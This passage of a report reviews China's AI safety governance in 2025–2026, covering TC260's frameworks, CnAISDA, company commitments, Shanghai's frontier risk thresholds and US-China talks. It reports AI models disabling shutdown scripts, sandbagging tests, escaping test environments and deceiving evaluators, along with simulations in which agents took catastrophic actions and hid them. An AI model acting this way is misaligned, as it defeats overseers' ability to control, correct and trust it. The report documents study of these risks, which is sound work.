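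Sheehan and Singer found the grading scheme rather general and bureaucratic, but TC260 moved quickly to develop it. Ten days after releasing the framework, it invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. The framework's drafters also wanted industry regulators to adapt the scheme. In January 2026, TC260 released a related draft guide on using AI safely, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). Data centres under the health, education and emergency ministries and two of the largest state banks helped write it, so some of the sectors that would have to apply the work were already involved.

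### Framework 3.0

TC260 issued the next version on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data centre among the bodies that drafted it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes of risk and the grading, but gives far more space to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It has a separate appendix on managing agents, and new sections on cyberattacks and on robots and other AI with a physical body. The drafters also recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision.

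Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a future possibility. Version 3.0 lists inherent flaws of models, including that they may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may go beyond what people can foresee and control.

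They are also more direct about open weights, acknowledging that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. They say that outsiders can hardly check a closed model's safeguards, which one company designs alone.

Version 3.0 is still not mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

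### Signals from the leadership

The leadership's 2025 texts carry more political weight than TC260's but contain much less detail. At a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. A government white paper on national security in May called for systems to oversee and evaluate AI safety but didn't name any specific type of AI risk.

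In August, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, a plan to spread AI through the economy and public life. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes their purpose as systematically promoting AI's use across society. The plan aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Its short passage on safety mentions opaque models, false answers and algorithmic discrimination, and repeats Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but sets no comparable target.

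TC260 followed Framework 2.0 a week later, on 22 September, with a practical guide to emergencies. The guide covers harmful content (such as illegal information or hacking instructions), data incidents (such as leaks) and cyberattacks on AI systems. It ranks incidents in four tiers by the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is in the top tier, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is in the second. Under the guide, companies should prepare response teams, monitor their systems, suspend a service if necessary and report significant incidents to regulators. The guide does not cover a model that escapes human control. AI Safety in China argues that the same reporting channels could later be used for such an event. This is plausible, although a company would first need a way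 to detect the loss of control.

In October, a plenum of the Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. They call for better laws, policies and ethical rules on AI, and list AI among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security. On 28 October, the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law and added Article 20, under which the state will support AI research, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is the highest-ranking AI text of the year, but it demands less of companies than the recommended standards do. It is in a chapter about what the state will promote, and it creates no new duty for developers.

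A general AI Law might have imposed such duties, but it had stalled. The State Council had promised a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work for AI's healthy development. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts, argued that the approach was evolving rather than stalling, and that small, targeted rules would come before a comprehensive law. In October 2026, Concordia AI was still reporting on experts' drafts.

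### Early drafts of binding rules, or a lower priority?

Sheehan and Singer read Framework 2.0 mainly as a plan for domestic regulation. It has an official English translation and cites China's global governance initiative, but the government released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. They also note that four months after the first version was released, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labelling standards came into force within the year.

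China had required labels on some synthetic content since 2023, before any of the frameworks existed, so labelling is weak evidence that the frameworks foreshadow regulation. Emotional dependence on human-like AI is a better example. Framework 2.0 named this risk in September 2025, and interim measures on human-like AI services took effect in mid-July 2026, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry bulletin from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. The framework may not have caused these measures, since the CAC could already have been planning them while it guided the drafting. Even so, a close reader of the framework in 2025 would have had ten months' notice.

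In the one case where frontier risk's path into a standard is clear, the drafters removed it, and a year later they left it out again. Geopolitechs suggests that TC260 might also return to the subject every September because the CAC had become cautious about new binding laws, and annual frameworks were an easy way for it to stay influential. If so, a growing list of dangers in the frameworks does not necessarily mean that binding rules are close.

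Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules, and that the government gives development more weight than risk in both words and practice. Framework 3.0 still calls promoting innovation the first priority. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT acknowledged the risk of loss of control in a safety report published after Framework 2.0, but ranked it a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

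These texts do not show how companies responded. The CAC publishes lists of registered services but not their self-assessments, so outsiders cannot see how a model performed on the required questions. It is even harder to find out whether a developer followed voluntary advice, such as removing weapons data from its training material, unless the company discloses it or someone tests the model.

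## Safety institutions, company commitments and diplomacy

Chinese research institutes, companies and diplomats also made voluntary promises about frontier risk in 2025. Promises are easy to make, so they count as evidence mainly when action followed, such as funding for a new institute or published test results.

### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. But when the United States convened an international network of institutes a year later, China was not among its ten members. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes speculation that China was absent because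 its agencies had moved too slowly, or because the organisers wanted only like-minded partners.

On 11 February 2025, eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists the founders:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
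- three state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two government-affiliated think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and CnAISDA's most prominent advocate, wrote that it had government support. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the first serving official to confirm this in public was Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July.

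The British and American institutes are part of their governments and test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) puts the British institute's initial budget at £50 million a year and its full-time staff at more than 100. The paper found no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA, which uses an address and phone number at Tsinghua. CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes, and it did not seem equipped to test models itself, though several of its members test models independently. It is a network of existing institutions, a form that Canada, France and India also chose, so its structure does not in itself show weak commitment.

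The people behind CnAISDA are the best reason to take it seriously. They include Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Yao told WAIC in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. At its launch, CnAISDA proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks" and called for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. When France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier, neither discussed whether people might lose control of advanced AI.

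Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. Even the name varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. They suggested that WAIC in July 2025 would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, judged by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier risk and whether concrete commitments followed.

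CnAISDA organised the first WAIC plenary devoted to safety, but the most specific outcome was a revised set of voluntary company commitments. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that humans should always control AI, though Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of the year before. CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget, and *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which Singer and his co-authors published in AI Frontiers after the conference, concluded that it had taken little substantive action against risks of global scale. It was therefore mainly a diplomatic body in 2025, although several of the people who built it had warned about catastrophic risk for years.

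CnAISDA also had difficulties as a diplomatic body. In March 2025, the US government put one of its founding members, the Beijing Academy of AI, on the Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing gives American researchers a reason to avoid the academy, though it doesn't forbid them from talking to it.

### Company commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed the AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with CAICT, drafted the commitments. The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their software and hardware, be more open to outside oversight, and advance frontier safety research. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing.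 It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies as examples.

The international commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are more demanding in one respect, because signatories promise to publish a safety framework with thresholds, levels of risk at which they must act. Without thresholds, a company can find something alarming when it tests a model and still release it without breaking its commitments. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed in Seoul, and two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, had signed by the time of the Paris summit. According to AI Frontiers, none of the three had fulfilled the commitments by the second half of 2025, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

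CAICT and the alliance released the revised Chinese commitments at CnAISDA's plenary in July. The first five did not change. The sixth now included preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, but it did not define those risks. It also no longer mentioned AI agents or robots. A new seventh commitment covered international dialogue. A new website listed five more signatories, among them the phone makers Honor and Vivo, and summarised 43 practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found the disclosures generic, with little about what any individual company did.

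It is unclear whether DeepSeek accepted the revised text. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which would include DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both could be right if the website counts everyone who signed either version.

DeepSeek's safety report in *Nature* that September was far more detailed than anything on the website, but it followed requests from the journal's referees, so the commitments deserve little credit for it. Companies took more visible steps in 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in October.

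### Shanghai's framework for frontier risk

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets risk thresholds. It covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI that conducts AI research without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

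For these dangers, the framework uses two kinds of threshold. The lower is a yellow line, which serves as an early warning. A developer whose model crosses it should strengthen safeguards and restrict who can use the model. The upper is a red line, which marks what the framework defines as an intolerable risk. A developer whose model reaches it should suspend development or release. The early warning matters especially for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

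The same two organisations tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against these lines. Their technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found that no model had crossed a red line and that all stayed below the yellow line for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception and scheming, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

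This last result is the most worrying because the testers did not know how much practical help the models could give someone making a weapon. The results were also soon out of date. By August 2026, Concordia's separate risk monitor was reporting that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

AI Frontiers calls the tests a significant advance for China, where evaluators had previously done little work on deception or biological and chemical weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Chinese researchers therefore had the knowledge and tools to run such tests two months before DeepSeek published a safety report that included none.

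The framework is voluntary, and adoption is its weak point. Neither Concordia AI nor AI Frontiers names a commercial developer that adopted it in 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can test other developers' models once they are available, but it cannot stop a release.

### Scientists' warnings and research

Leading Chinese scientists were more outspoken than the companies. From 22 to 25 July 2025, Chinese and foreign experts met in Shanghai for the fourth International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in 2023. In a joint statement, the Shanghai Consensus, they asked frontier developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe, called for worldwide red lines on AI behaviour that others can verify, and urged investment in AI that is safe by design.

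The signatories included Yao, Xue, Fu, and the foreign computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement warned that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, whereas earlier IDAIS statements had treated the worst dangers largely as future ones. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, also signed, but that does not commit the company to a red line.

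Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, gave a similar warning at WAIC. He argued that AI already showed some ability to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could go beyond what people can predict or control. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. His speech shows that someone with access to the top leadership holds this view, but not that he shared it with the Politburo or that its members agreed.

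CAICT, a founding member of CnAISDA, had a more mixed position. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the CnAISDA plenary that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But CAICT later gave only medium-to-low priority to loss of control, one of the main dangers in the Shanghai Consensus. Official attention to this risk then grew. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged it.

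Chinese experts also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its expert panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng was one of its writers.

Much Chinese technical research addresses the same problems as research abroad. *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), by researchers from Tsinghua, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and elsewhere, tested whether AI agents would take catastrophic actions in simulated emergencies such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI reports that the researchers ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. Many models chose harmful actions without any malicious prompting and then tried to conceal them, and models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous. Behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real use.

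Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu studied how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. In their method, a person judges a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. People often found this easier and were more accurate. Current models were poor at criticising their own work in the same way, so the method still needs human judges.

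By late 2025, *AI Safety in China* was also reporting work on measuring the risk that agents copy themselves and on defending models against malicious fine-tuning. Such defenses could help with a central weakness of open-weight models. *AI Frontiers* still judged the Chinese safety field far less mature than the American one. By Concordia's count, the number of WAIC forums on AI safety and governance barely grew, from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

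### From Davos to the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. He called it a "gray rhino", a threat that is likely but neglected, and said China would not take part in reckless competition. Concordia AI gives the phrase some weight because officials rarely apply it to a specific risk and its earlier use in finance coincided with government action. But Ding was also criticising American restrictions on technology, and promising restraint required little sacrifice from China.

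Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit in February as Xi's special representative. He was more senior than the vice minister China had sent to Bletchley Park. China signed the final statement along with more than 60 other parties, while the United States and Britain did not. The statement mainly promoted AI development and contained no concrete safety protocols, so signing it doesn't show that China was more committed to safety.

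The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC in July, was more specific. It proposed shared platforms for safety tests, with countries recognising each other's results, a global system for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. It also supported United Nations plans for a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. But the plan appeared in the conference's name instead of the central government's, and it did not say which agencies would carry it out.

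Li Qiang's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation was vague at first, with three broad goals, a tentative headquarters in Shanghai and no timetable. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Brazil. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. The day after the signing, Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time.

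China kept this promise, and quickly by diplomatic standards. But the organisation's purpose includes development and wider access to AI as well as safety. Its members come mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, so it gives China no direct way to agree safety tests with the United States. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre that Fu Ying leads, notes that some people in American policy circles see the organisation as a rival to a US-led grouping, which could make such an agreement harder.

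### Talks with the United States

The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in May 2024, and later that year they agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. When Xi and Trump met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the main result was a fragile trade truce, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025). The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks again by the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

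During that visit, the two presidents agreed to start a new dialogue. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted it to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations. Xi and Trump approved the alert channel at the White House later that month.

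Such a channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua, warned before the May summit that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A prompt message could prevent that mistake if the sender knows what went wrong and the recipient believes the message. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

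Bessent also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which requires more trust than sending alerts. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that China would accept mutual exchanges on testing and incidents but would not submit to reviews designed by the United States alone. Before one of the year's summits, McGuire doubted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a channel approved by the leaders will not produce a working process unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on the results.

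Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an intention to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but no new agreement on AI. The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.
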